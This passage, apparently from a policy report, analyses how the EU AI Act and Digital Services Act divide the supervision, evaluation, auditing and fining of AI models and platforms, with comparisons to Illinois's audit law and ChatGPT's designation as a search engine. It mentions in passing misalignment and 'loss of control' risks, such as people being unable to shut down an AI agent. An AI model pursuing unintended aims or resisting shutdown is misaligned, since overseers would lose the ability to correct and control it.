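Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act does not list those means. Such a provider could still hire outside evaluators, or try to persuade the Commission that its internal tests are good enough.

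Companies that do not sign the Code give up legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

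### What the AI Office can do

The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that this delay gave providers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the rules.

The AI Office would normally begin by requesting documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to check compliance. Much of this should already be in the model report if the provider has signed the Code. For other providers, the request may give the AI Office its first detailed look at how they test their models.

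The next step is an evaluation, which Article 92 of the AI Act allows in two situations after the AI Office has consulted the AI Board. The first is when the documents are not enough to tell whether the provider has complied. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert does not oblige the AI Office to act, but it gives scientists outside the Commission a formal way to prompt an evaluation. To investigate systemic risks, the AI Office need not first show that the provider's documents were inadequate.

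Before requesting access to the model, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details the procedure. The Commission finds experts through an open call or a procurement procedure, or picks them directly from the scientific panel. It considers whether they have shared owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but cannot choose one. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have.

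If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can ask the provider under Article 93 to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine under Article 101 as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

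The Commission does not have to follow this order. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, so a case can go straight from the first step to the last. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement to order them.

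This work takes skilled staff. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

### How this compares with a platform audit

| | Platform audit under the DSA | Outside evaluation under the Code | Evaluation by the AI Office |
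|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The platform | The provider | The AI Office or the Commission |
| Who pays? | The platform | Presumably the provider, as the Code has no rule on fees | The Commission |
| How often? | Every year | Before release, and again when the provider has to redo its assessment | No schedule |
| To what standard? | Reasonable assurance that the platform complied with the law | Scientifically rigorous, reproducible tests | No fixed standard |
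| What is published? | The audit report, with redactions | A summary by the provider, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | No duty to publish anything |

Outside evaluation under the Code is better timed than a platform audit because it takes place before a model's release. More than a year can pass between a feature's launch on a platform and the first public audit report that covers it. Outside evaluation must also include technical tests of the model, which the first platform auditors seldom ran.

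Unlike a platform auditor, an outside evaluator gives no opinion on whether the company obeyed the law. Only the provider checks, in a yearly review of itself, whether it set sensible risk tiers, reported incidents on time and kept to its own framework, unless the AI Office decides to look.

The independence rules also differ. The DSA bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has recently sold that platform certain other services. The Code prohibits financial dependence but has no fixed waiting period, so an evaluator could advise a developer one month and test its model the next, as long as the evaluator did not depend on the income.

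### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois has chosen an approach closer to the DSA's. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 7 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. California and New York regulate the same companies, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that they have no comparable requirement. Cooley (2026), another law firm, likens the Illinois requirement to the DSA's third-party audits.

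Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, audits start in 2028. They apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, as under the DSA. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs experience of working with specialists in the safety of advanced models.

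The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, much less than the maximum fines in the EU.

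The auditor checks the company's compliance and does not have to test the model. The company writes its own framework, much as a platform supplies its own benchmarks, so it could still receive a good report if the framework is weak. The law also covers a narrower range of harms than the AI Act. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

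The Illinois audits could still be useful in Europe, because large developers such as OpenAI and Google sell their models in both places and the AI Office will be able to read the published reports. Compliance with EU law is less useful in Illinois, which can accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of its own requirements, but not compliance with an EU law.

### Should the EU make model audits compulsory?

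The main argument for compulsory audits is that a provider now makes most of the important decisions about its own model. It sets the risk tiers, runs many of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough for release, while competitors may be about to release their models. The Code reduces this conflict of interest by bringing in outsiders, but a company can decline to sign or use one of the exceptions. An audit required by law would apply to Meta as well as OpenAI. It would also give the AI Office regular evidence, even when the Office lacks the time to investigate.

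The most common reply is that too few people can do the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes outside assessment as a young field in which few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they are among the companies that would be audited, but the Code's second exception is based on the same concern. If the law required an outside evaluation and no competent evaluator was available, a provider would have to delay its release or hire an incompetent evaluator.

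The severity of the shortage would depend on what the law required. If 15 providers each needed one compliance audit a year, there would be fewer audits than the 19 done on platforms in the first DSA cycle. Technical tests of every new model for each systemic risk would need far more specialists. A legal requirement would probably also bring more firms into the field, because evaluators could count on regular work, but their entry would take some years.

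Giving an outside team access to a model's weights, or to a version without safeguards, also creates a security risk because thieves have one more target. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, take this risk seriously but still argue that evaluators should look beyond a model's outputs. They discuss technical safeguards for remote evaluations that would protect both the evaluators and the developer's data. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. These measures reduce the risk of theft but make the auditor's work harder for anyone else to check later.

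The third reply is that the methods are immature. The Frontier Model Forum points out that no technical standards exist for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Some variety is useful. In a robustness assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes it, outsiders deliberately use different methods from the developer's to test the developer's safety claims. But two competent auditors could then reach different conclusions about the same model, which is a problem if a company's right to sell it depends on the audit's result.

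These objections apply less to an Illinois-style audit, which checks whether a company followed its framework, reported its incidents and described its tests accurately, than to an audit that has to certify a model as safe. Auditors already have methods for checking records and internal controls, and they would seldom need the model's weights. But critics found that firms checked procedures more thoroughly than results in the first platform audits, and an Illinois-style audit would have the same weakness. The EU could reduce this problem by combining the technical evaluations that the Code already requires with a yearly compliance audit for all providers of models with systemic risk, and by having the auditor check whether a provider that claimed an exception was entitled to it.

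## Does complying with one law count towards the other, and who supervises?

A company that has managed its risks as the DSA requires can argue that it has also met part of the AI Act, but the legal basis is weak because the argument rests on recital 118 of the AI Act, which no article repeats. The AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) changed supervision but not that recital. The AI Office now enforces the AI Act for AI systems in designated services, while other Commission staff enforce the DSA against the same services.

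### What recital 118 presumes

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118* reproduces the wording. When a designated service embeds an AI model or system, the DSA's risk-management framework applies to it. "Consequently", the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

The presumption is meant to avoid duplicate work. If a social network has already studied how its chatbot could mislead voters, a second report on the same danger would add cost but little safety. The presumption works in only one direction, so a social network that buys a model from a careful developer must still carry out its own DSA risk assessment.

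The recital does not list the "corresponding" duties. Since it refers to risk management, the obvious match is the duty in Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Most of a model provider's other duties have no counterpart in the DSA, which does not require anyone to protect a model from theft, summarise its training data or report serious incidents to the AI Office. Whether model evaluation has a counterpart is debatable. A platform may test its chatbot as part of a risk assessment, but the DSA does not require the standardised, state-of-the-art tests that Article 55 requires.

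The presumption also applies only "to the extent that" a designated service embeds the model. A developer that sells the same model to banks and hospitals must still assess the risks of those uses. Article 55 concerns the model as a whole, so the developer would save little work.

Read literally, the presumption applies because the platform is subject to the DSA's risk rules, whether or not it obeys them. A model would benefit as soon as a social network embedded it, even if the network's auditor later gave a negative opinion. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and a negative conclusion on the platform's risk assessment would be good evidence against the presumption. Codes of practice, by contrast, "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to recital 41 of the AI Omnibus. Oddly, a developer could therefore gain more, on paper, from one contract with a social network than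 from following the Code of Practice's whole chapter on safety and security.

### Who has to find the risks outside the DSA?

The exception applies once someone has identified a significant risk that the DSA does not cover, but the recital does not specify who. The model's provider knows the model best, but it could only be sure that no such risk exists by carrying out the full assessment that the presumption was meant to spare it.

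Karathanasis (2025), in *AI Act and DSA*, calls this problem "over-assessment". He argues that because both laws are vague, providers carry out exhaustive and costly evaluations to prove compliance or to deal with the presumption. He expects the burden to fall hardest on small companies, but that seems less likely here because few small companies train models with systemic risk.

The AI Office could also identify the risk by evaluating the model, or the scientific panel could send it a qualified alert. But if the AI Office started by presuming that a provider had complied, it would have less reason to look for the risk.

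In practice, the exception may cover more cases than the rule. Karathanasis gives examples of model risks that the DSA does not fully address: harmful capabilities, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the most capable models, so these models are also the most likely to pose such risks.

### Can a platform's compliance cover another company's duties?

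Article 55 binds the provider of the model, and the DSA's risk rules bind the provider of the designated service. When these are different companies, the model's provider can argue that the presumption in the recital still covers it, because the presumption applies to the model rather than to a particular company.

There are good reasons to reject that argument. The developer would get credit for work it neither did nor controlled, and the company that did the work may know little about how the developer trained the model. Several designated services could also embed the same model, and if one assessed it well and another badly, it would be unclear whether the developer had complied.

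Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament. They argue that a platform using another company's AI system has duties separate from that company's, even if the duties are connected. They think the risk-management duties overlap only when one company has both roles, and they call this overlap "very narrow".

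The study gives the example of Google Search, which shows answers written by Google's Gemini model. According to the study, this does not automatically make Google a provider of a general-purpose AI model, since Google is only using the model. That is hard to reconcile with recital 97 of the AI Act, under which a company that builds its own model into its own product has placed the model on the market. Google also sells access to Gemini separately. The overlap has grown since the study appeared, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT, whose provider also makes the underlying model. Meta and the group that owns X and xAI also run designated services and develop models.

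The study also misstates the exception as applying to risks not covered by the AI Act, when the recital refers to risks not covered by the DSA.

### How much weight does a recital carry?

The European Court of Justice held in *Nilsson*, a 1998 cattle-breeding case (available on BAILII, a free database of judgments), that a law's preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the law's actual provisions. EU law stopped member states from restricting semen from Belgian Blue bulls once another member state had accepted the bulls for artificial insemination. A Swedish court asked whether a country could still restrict it by relying on a recital, part of the preamble, about keeping breeding animals free from hereditary defects.

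By the same reasoning, a provider that ignored Article 55 could not avoid a fine by citing recital 118, because Article 55 contains no exception for models in designated services.

Lawmakers can write an article that makes compliance with one law count under another, as the European Parliament and Council of the EU did in the AI Omnibus. Under the new Article 42(3), high-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Another amendment lets organisations reuse parts of a data protection assessment when they assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights. Lawmakers added no such article for the DSA.

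This makes the DSA and the AI Act something of an exception. The European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) examined 54 EU laws that interact with the DSA and found that, where rules overlap, lawmakers have generally specified which ones apply.

Recital 118 can still influence how the Commission interprets the AI Act. A provider that does not follow the Code of Practice has to show in another way that it complies, and it could submit a platform's risk assessment and audit report as part of its evidence. The Commission would then decide how much these documents proved about the model.

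### The AI Office's new power over AI systems

The Commission has two separate powers under the AI Act, and the AI Office exercises both.

The older power covers models. Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive right to enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models.

The newer power covers AI systems. Graux and colleagues explain that the original Act already gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The AI Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to make these powers exclusive and extend them to companies in the same "undertaking", roughly the same corporate group.

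Article 75(1)(b) adds all AI systems that "constitute" a designated service or that a company has integrated into one, no matter who made the model. The system does not need to use a general-purpose model. A system that recommends videos or selects advertisements could therefore come under the AI Office if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

The AI Office's exclusive competence always covers the provider of such a system. It covers a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. The table shows the result when a social network adds another company's chatbot, which runs on a third company's model, and the three companies are unrelated.

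| Company | Duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | AI Act duties for models | AI Office, under Article 88 |
| Provider of the chatbot | AI Act duties for AI systems | AI Office, under Article 75 |
| Social network | AI Act duties as a deployer | National authority |
| Social network | DSA duties on systemic risk and audits | Commission staff responsible for the DSA |
| Advertiser that uses the chatbot to make a campaign | AI Act duties as a deployer | National authority |

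The social network thus stays partly under national supervision, even though the Commission designated it because of its reach across the EU. If it offered the chatbot under its own brand, it would become the provider, and the AI Office would supervise it in both roles. X and xAI belong to the same group, so the AI Office is responsible for both in relation to Grok.

Much therefore depends on what "undertaking" means. Czechia and Italy both called the term unclear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects member states' reactions to a draft of the AI Omnibus. Italy suggested "group" instead if lawmakers meant all companies under the same economic control. The final text kept "undertaking" without adding a definition.

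The rules the AI Office can enforce depend on whether a case concerns the model or the system. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The AI Office would use its power over systems if an image editor in a social network broke this rule. It would use its power over models if the developer of the underlying model had failed to evaluate it properly, and it could open either case without the other.

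For now, the main rules that the AI Office can enforce against systems in designated services are the bans and the transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated images. The rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027. Some of those systems, mostly biometric ones, will then need an outside assessment before launch, rather than every year. An ordinary chatbot will not need one. For systems under its supervision, the AI Office will be responsible for the assessment, which the Commission will entrust to a notified body, an organisation officially approved for such work, at the provider's expense.

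### The DSA as the "first point of entry"

Under Recital 32 of the AI Omnibus, the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing an AI system that is part of a designated service. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

This gives the platform audit a role in supervising AI systems, but a smaller one than recital 118 might suggest. Under recital 118, a company is presumed to have met its duties, whereas recital 32 only indicates where supervisors should look first, and they may still find that the company has broken the law.

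No article repeats the phrase "first point of entry". Under Article 75a, the AI Office can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can use its powers even earlier, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It does not have to wait for a platform audit. This matters because an auditor may not report on a new feature until more than a year after its launch. On the most workable reading, the AI Office should consult any existing DSA documents and act without them when it has to.

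Those documents will often not settle whether a system is on the AI Act's list of banned practices, because a platform auditor examines compliance with the DSA and has no duty to decide that. Recital 32 partly addresses this by allowing, but not requiring, the Commission staff who review the DSA documents to ask the AI Office whether a ban applies. They can also ask about the results of any risk assessment a company has made under the AI Act.

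### Limits on sharing evidence

The same recital makes the DSA documents harder for the AI Office to use, because supervisors may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees".

Suppose a social network gives the Commission its unredacted DSA risk assessment, which shows that its image filter fails in 5% of cases. The DSA staff could use this figure in a case about poor risk mitigation. The AI Office would need the company's permission to use it to show that the image editor lacked adequate safeguards, and a company under investigation has little reason to agree.

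In the other direction, Article 75a(8) sets a binding limit. Information that the AI Office collects with its powers over AI systems "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act. The article has no exception for companies that consent. A recital cannot override an article, so it is doubtful that consent would let the DSA staff use the AI Office's file.

Article 75a(8) does not distinguish between systems and models, and both come under the AI Act, so the AI Office can use what it learns about a chatbot in a case about the model behind it.

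The limit protects companies from a supervisor that collects documents for one purpose and uses them for another. When the AI Office requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose so that the company knows the possible consequences of its answer. But the DSA staff and the AI Office both belong to the Commission, and under recital 32 they are expected to consult each other. An AI Office official might advise on a confidential risk assessment and later have to disregard it in an AI Act investigation.

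The AI Office can send its own request for the same document, and it can use the unredacted parts of the platform's published reports. The limit therefore delays cases more often than it blocks them. The greater danger is that the AI Office never learns that a useful document exists.

The recital containing the rule was already in the draft that member states commented on in early 2026, but the Council of the EU recorded no remarks on it from any of the 21 governments that replied.

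### Double punishment and maximum fines

A company that runs a designated service and also makes the AI inside it could face fines under both laws. The table gives the maximum fines for a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion.

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: for example, failing to assess systemic risks | 6% of turnover | €600 million |
| AI Act, Article 101: breach of the rules for general-purpose AI models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
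| AI Act, Article 99(3): providing or using a banned AI system | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | €700 million |
| AI Act, Article 99(4): breach of other rules for AI systems | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million |
| AI Act, Article 99(5): giving the AI Office incorrect information about a system | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | €100 million |

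Article 75c applies the Article 99 fines to cases that the AI Office brings over AI systems. It also allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company obey an order. For this company, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

If the company received the maximum fine under each of the DSA, Article 101 and Article 99(3), it would owe €1.6 billion, or 16% of its turnover. It is very unlikely to pay that much for a single product. Under the principle of *ne bis in idem*, authorities may not simply punish the same conduct again. Recital 32 requires them to respect this principle and to take account of earlier fines on the same provider for the same conduct, so that the total is proportionate. Article 99(7) also makes earlier fines for the same activity a factor in setting the amount.

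A second fine is still possible. Suppose the company launches an image editor that undresses people in photographs, and the Commission fines it €400 million under the DSA for failing to assess the risks before launch. The AI Office then finds that the editor is a banned system. If it thinks the whole episode deserves €600 million, it could add about €200 million. The recital contains no formula, so the AI Office would have to justify the figure.

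The company would argue that both cases concern the same launch. The Commission could answer that failing to write a risk assessment and selling a system without safeguards are different acts, and that each law protects people differently. The outcome could be worth hundreds of millions of euros.

Recital 32 refers to fines imposed "through a final decision", so a fine that the company is still challenging in court may not count yet. If the social network and the model's developer are unrelated, each can receive its own fine, because neither is being punished twice.

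Settling one case does not necessarily end the other. Under Article 75b, the AI Office can accept a company's promises, make them binding and close its investigation. That decision covers only the AI Act, so the DSA staff could still demand different changes to the same filter.

### The dispute over central supervision

The European Parliament and Council of the EU justified central supervision by citing the size of these services and the "complex and large societal harms" they can cause. They also wanted the Commission to enforce the DSA, the rules for AI systems and the rules for models consistently. Another, more practical reason was that many member states had been slow to set up their own systems for supervising AI.

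Graux and colleagues noted that the company that generates content and the platform that hosts it might judge the same material differently, and that enforcement might be dispersed among several authorities. Central supervision could reduce this problem. But they also had doubts about the AI Office, because it has no separate legal personality and depends on the Commission for its priorities and staff. They suggested giving it more autonomy in the long term and moving it towards the model of a separate EU agency.

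The AI Omnibus did not do this. A new paragraph in Article 64 promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but it sets no amount, and the funding is subject to the normal EU budget procedure.

Some member states objected to the transfer of power. Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters, urged lawmakers to wait until they could judge whether the DSA's division of powers had worked. It proposed that the AI Office act on designated services only if the authority in the company's home country had not acted on the same infringement. Estonia called the exclusive competence "legally questionable" and wanted to limit it to cross-border cases. That limit would have changed little for designated services, which are so large that they nearly always operate across borders.

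Austria objected on grounds of independence, arguing that an authority with political functions should not supervise AI used by the police, border agencies or courts. The final text exempts many of these systems from the AI Office's competence over companies that make both the model and the system. It has no matching exemption for AI systems in designated services, where these uses should be rare.

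Civil society groups criticised the regulation more broadly. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and several of its members, including Amnesty International, urged the European Parliament to reject it. They objected that the Commission had reopened the AI Act before many of its rules applied, relied heavily on discussions with industry and produced no robust impact assessment. Their main concern was that the rules would be weaker and apply later, which a stronger supervisor cannot fix.

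EDRi also listed Article 77 among the safeguards that the AI Omnibus weakened or complicated. This article gives bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, access to documents that companies keep under the AI Act. These bodies must now request the documents from the authority that supervises the AI system. For a chatbot in a designated service, that authority is the AI Office in Brussels, so an equality body investigating discrimination in its own country would have to apply there. Lawmakers added wording that preserves any power these bodies have under other laws to ask the company directly.

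A national supervisor can similarly ask the AI Office to act if it has good reason to suspect that the provider of an AI system in a designated service has broken the AI Act. Within four months, the AI Office must reply that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. If the AI Office declines, the national supervisor cannot bring its own AI Act case against the provider.

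## Which checks are done twice, and which are done by nobody?

The AI Act's checks start from what a model can do, while the DSA's start from what happens on a service. The table shows where they overlap. It covers the case where a model with systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, is part of a designated service and the model's provider has signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice.

"Yes" means the rules direct the checker to consider the risk. "Partly" means they do so only for some forms of the risk, or only on one reading of the law. "Can" means the AI Office may look at the risk but does not have to. The last column shows how many laws call for a check, so "twice" means both the DSA and the AI Act do.

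| Risk | Platform auditor | Model provider | Outside evaluator | AI Office | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Yes | Partly | Partly | Can, for some kinds | Once, but twice for some sexual images |
| Fundamental rights | Yes | Partly | Partly | Can, for some kinds | Usually once |
| Elections | Yes | Partly | Partly | Can, for some kinds | Once for factual errors, twice for mass persuasion |
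| Minors and wellbeing | Yes, but disputed for ChatGPT | Partly | Partly | Can, for some kinds | Once or not at all |
| Harmful manipulation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Can | Often twice |
| Cyber offence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Can | Usually once |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Can | Usually once |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Yes | Can | Once |

A "yes" can still mean a limited check, because a platform auditor may never measure the risk itself and a provider can use one of the Code's exceptions to avoid outside evaluation.

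### The disputed cells

A provider's argument that weaker models can also make sexual images has become less useful, because the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. If a social network's image editor makes fake nudes, the platform auditor examines how the network handled the risk, and the AI Office can examine the editor's safeguards. If a chatbot drafts fraudulent advertisements, the DSA is usually the only one of the two laws that calls for a check.

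The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights only when the harm comes from a model's advanced capabilities. Suppose a chatbot recommends lower-paid jobs to women. Much simpler models learn the same pattern, so the provider could argue for leaving it out of the systemic risk assessment. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Politico that the AI Act guidance was "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights", according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*.

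Election risks under the DSA partly overlap with harmful manipulation under the AI Act. Mass persuasion of voters concerns both laws, but a wrong polling date concerns only the DSA. Some manipulation falls outside the platform audit. For example, if a chatbot talks a company director into a ruinous contract, none of the DSA's listed harms clearly applies.

For minors and wellbeing, the hardest case is a teenager who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The Next Web argues that this is not a systemic risk in the AI Act's sense and, for ChatGPT, no longer clearly a DSA risk either. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. But enforcing a ban after the harm is different from checking regularly, and many cases of dependency would not meet the ban's conditions.

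The DSA's list of risks includes public health and public security, so a platform whose chatbot might explain how to grow a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers arguably has to assess those risks. An auditor who found no mention of them should ask why. The platform would probably point to the model provider's own tests, and few platform auditors could judge the quality of those tests. Loss of control is less closely related to the risks the DSA lists. An auditor might examine a wave of fake accounts created by an AI agent, but has no duty to find out whether people could still shut the agent down.

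### When the platform's owner also makes the model

X belongs to the same group as xAI, which makes Grok. Google puts answers written by its Gemini model into Google Search, which has 364 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Each group must assess the risks of its service, hire a platform auditor, evaluate its model and send the AI Office a model report. Agence Europe reported that the Commission had indicated that the DSA could cover large AI models "if they were integrated into another service already designated".

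The platform may have to assess an image generator of this kind before launch under the DSA, the model's developer has to consider intimate images under the Code, and the system's provider needs adequate safeguards to avoid the ban. A group that fills all three roles can run one set of tests and use the results for all three purposes. This saves money, but any mistake in the tests then affects all three assessments. If the testers wrote all their prompts in English, for example, none of the assessments will identify a weakness that appears only in Polish. The platform auditor has the best chance of noticing, because the European Commission's audit regulation requires auditors to ask how the platform considered regional and linguistic differences.

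When the platform and the model have the same owner, it is also easy for each document to rely on the other. The DSA risk assessment can state that the model's developer has dealt with dangerous requests, while the model report states that the platform's moderators will catch whatever gets through. Each statement may be reasonable on its own, and a reader would have to compare the two documents to discover that neither team tested the model and the moderation together. Limits on sharing evidence between the Commission's DSA staff and the AI Office make that comparison harder.

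The two laws can cover very different risks even within one company, as Google Search shows. A DSA risk assessment should cover media pluralism, which AI-written answers may harm by giving people less reason to visit news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data access rules to investigate this. Testing Gemini's capabilities would not reveal the problem, because it depends on where Google places the answers and how many people stop clicking. Gemini's hacking capabilities, by contrast, matter little on a results page but a great deal to the outside developers who buy access to the same model.

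### When the platform buys the model

Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has 119 million monthly EU users according to PPC Land, is the best documented example of a service that uses a model bought from another company. Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses OpenAI's GPT, and Lorente and Gardhouse reported in 2026 that Bing adds AI-written summaries to its results. If GPT writes some of those summaries, the duties divide as follows.

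| Task | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's training and tests | Yes | No |
| Summarise training data and have a copyright policy | Yes | No |
| Evaluate the model and reduce its AI Act systemic risks | Yes | No |
| Report the model's serious incidents to the AI Office | Yes | No |
| Meet the AI Act's rules for the finished system | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce the DSA risks of the summaries | No | Yes |
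| Hire and pay the platform auditor | No | Yes |

Neither company can pass its legal duties to the other by contract. Microsoft would take on a model provider's duties only if it retrained GPT heavily enough to become the provider of a new model.

Safeguards are harder to divide than duties. The European Union's list of possible measures against illegal sexual images includes cleaning data and training a model to refuse certain requests. Only the developer of a model like GPT can do most of that work. The list also includes prompt filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a way for people to report images, which a platform can add itself. A platform auditor can test how well the safeguards work together in the finished product. But if a forbidden image gets through, the auditor may be unable to tell whose safeguard failed, even though the European Commission's regulation requires the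 platform to help the auditor with information that a contractor holds.

OpenAI now supplies GPT to one search engine, Bing, and owns another, ChatGPT. When estimating the risk of a wrong conclusion, auditors have to consider, where applicable, the published audit reports of similar designated services. Bing's auditor might therefore learn from a future report on ChatGPT where GPT tends to fail. The first such report may not appear until 2028.

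### When the chatbot is the designated service

OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that from then on, both the company and the Commission treated it as subject to the DSA's ordinary rules for search engines, which include publishing user numbers every six months. Those numbers soon passed the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI counted 120.4 million average monthly EU users of the search function in the six months to September 2025, and 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up 54% in a year and more than four times the threshold.

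The Commission took just under a year to decide what to do about the first of these figures. The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and "returns results in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. A paragraph of generated text can count as a format. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* accepts that this argument has some weight but notes that generative AI had no such role in 2022, when lawmakers wrote the definition.

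Calling ChatGPT a platform instead would have had a serious drawback. EU law generally protects platforms from liability for material their users upload. The Next Web argues that the label would have suggested that ChatGPT's answers are also other people's material, although OpenAI's own model writes them.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and said it would supervise the service with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. The Commission says OpenAI must comply by January 2027, while PPC Land gives the deadline as the end of December 2026. By then OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks, set up an independent compliance function, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of advertisements, which it began showing to European users in August.

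#### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it as a search engine, but its announcement didn't explain how the rest of the service would be treated. Before the decision, the law professor Joris van Hoboken said in comments reported by PYMNTS that the Commission could limit the designation to search or cover everything the model does. The full text of the decision was still unpublished in early September, so lawyers have had to base their arguments on a press release.

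The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives an example of the narrow reading. The DSA's strictest rules apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine" and asked the Commission how existing rules cover emotional dependency and addictive design.

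The narrow reading is difficult to apply. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, and note that the software automatically determines when to search. One conversation could therefore move in and out of the DSA's strictest rules several times without the user noticing. An auditor who wanted to sample only search answers would have to rely on OpenAI's logs to find them. PPC Land adds that the boundaries between the assistant, its memory of past conversations and its advertising are not fixed either.

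Under the wider reading, chat is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Chat and search share an interface and a model, and what a user has said in chat can shape the next search answer. This makes chat a strong candidate for a related system, at least where it affects information about elections, health or news. Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that a model answering from memory serves the same purpose as a search engine because its training has compressed much of the web into its parameters.

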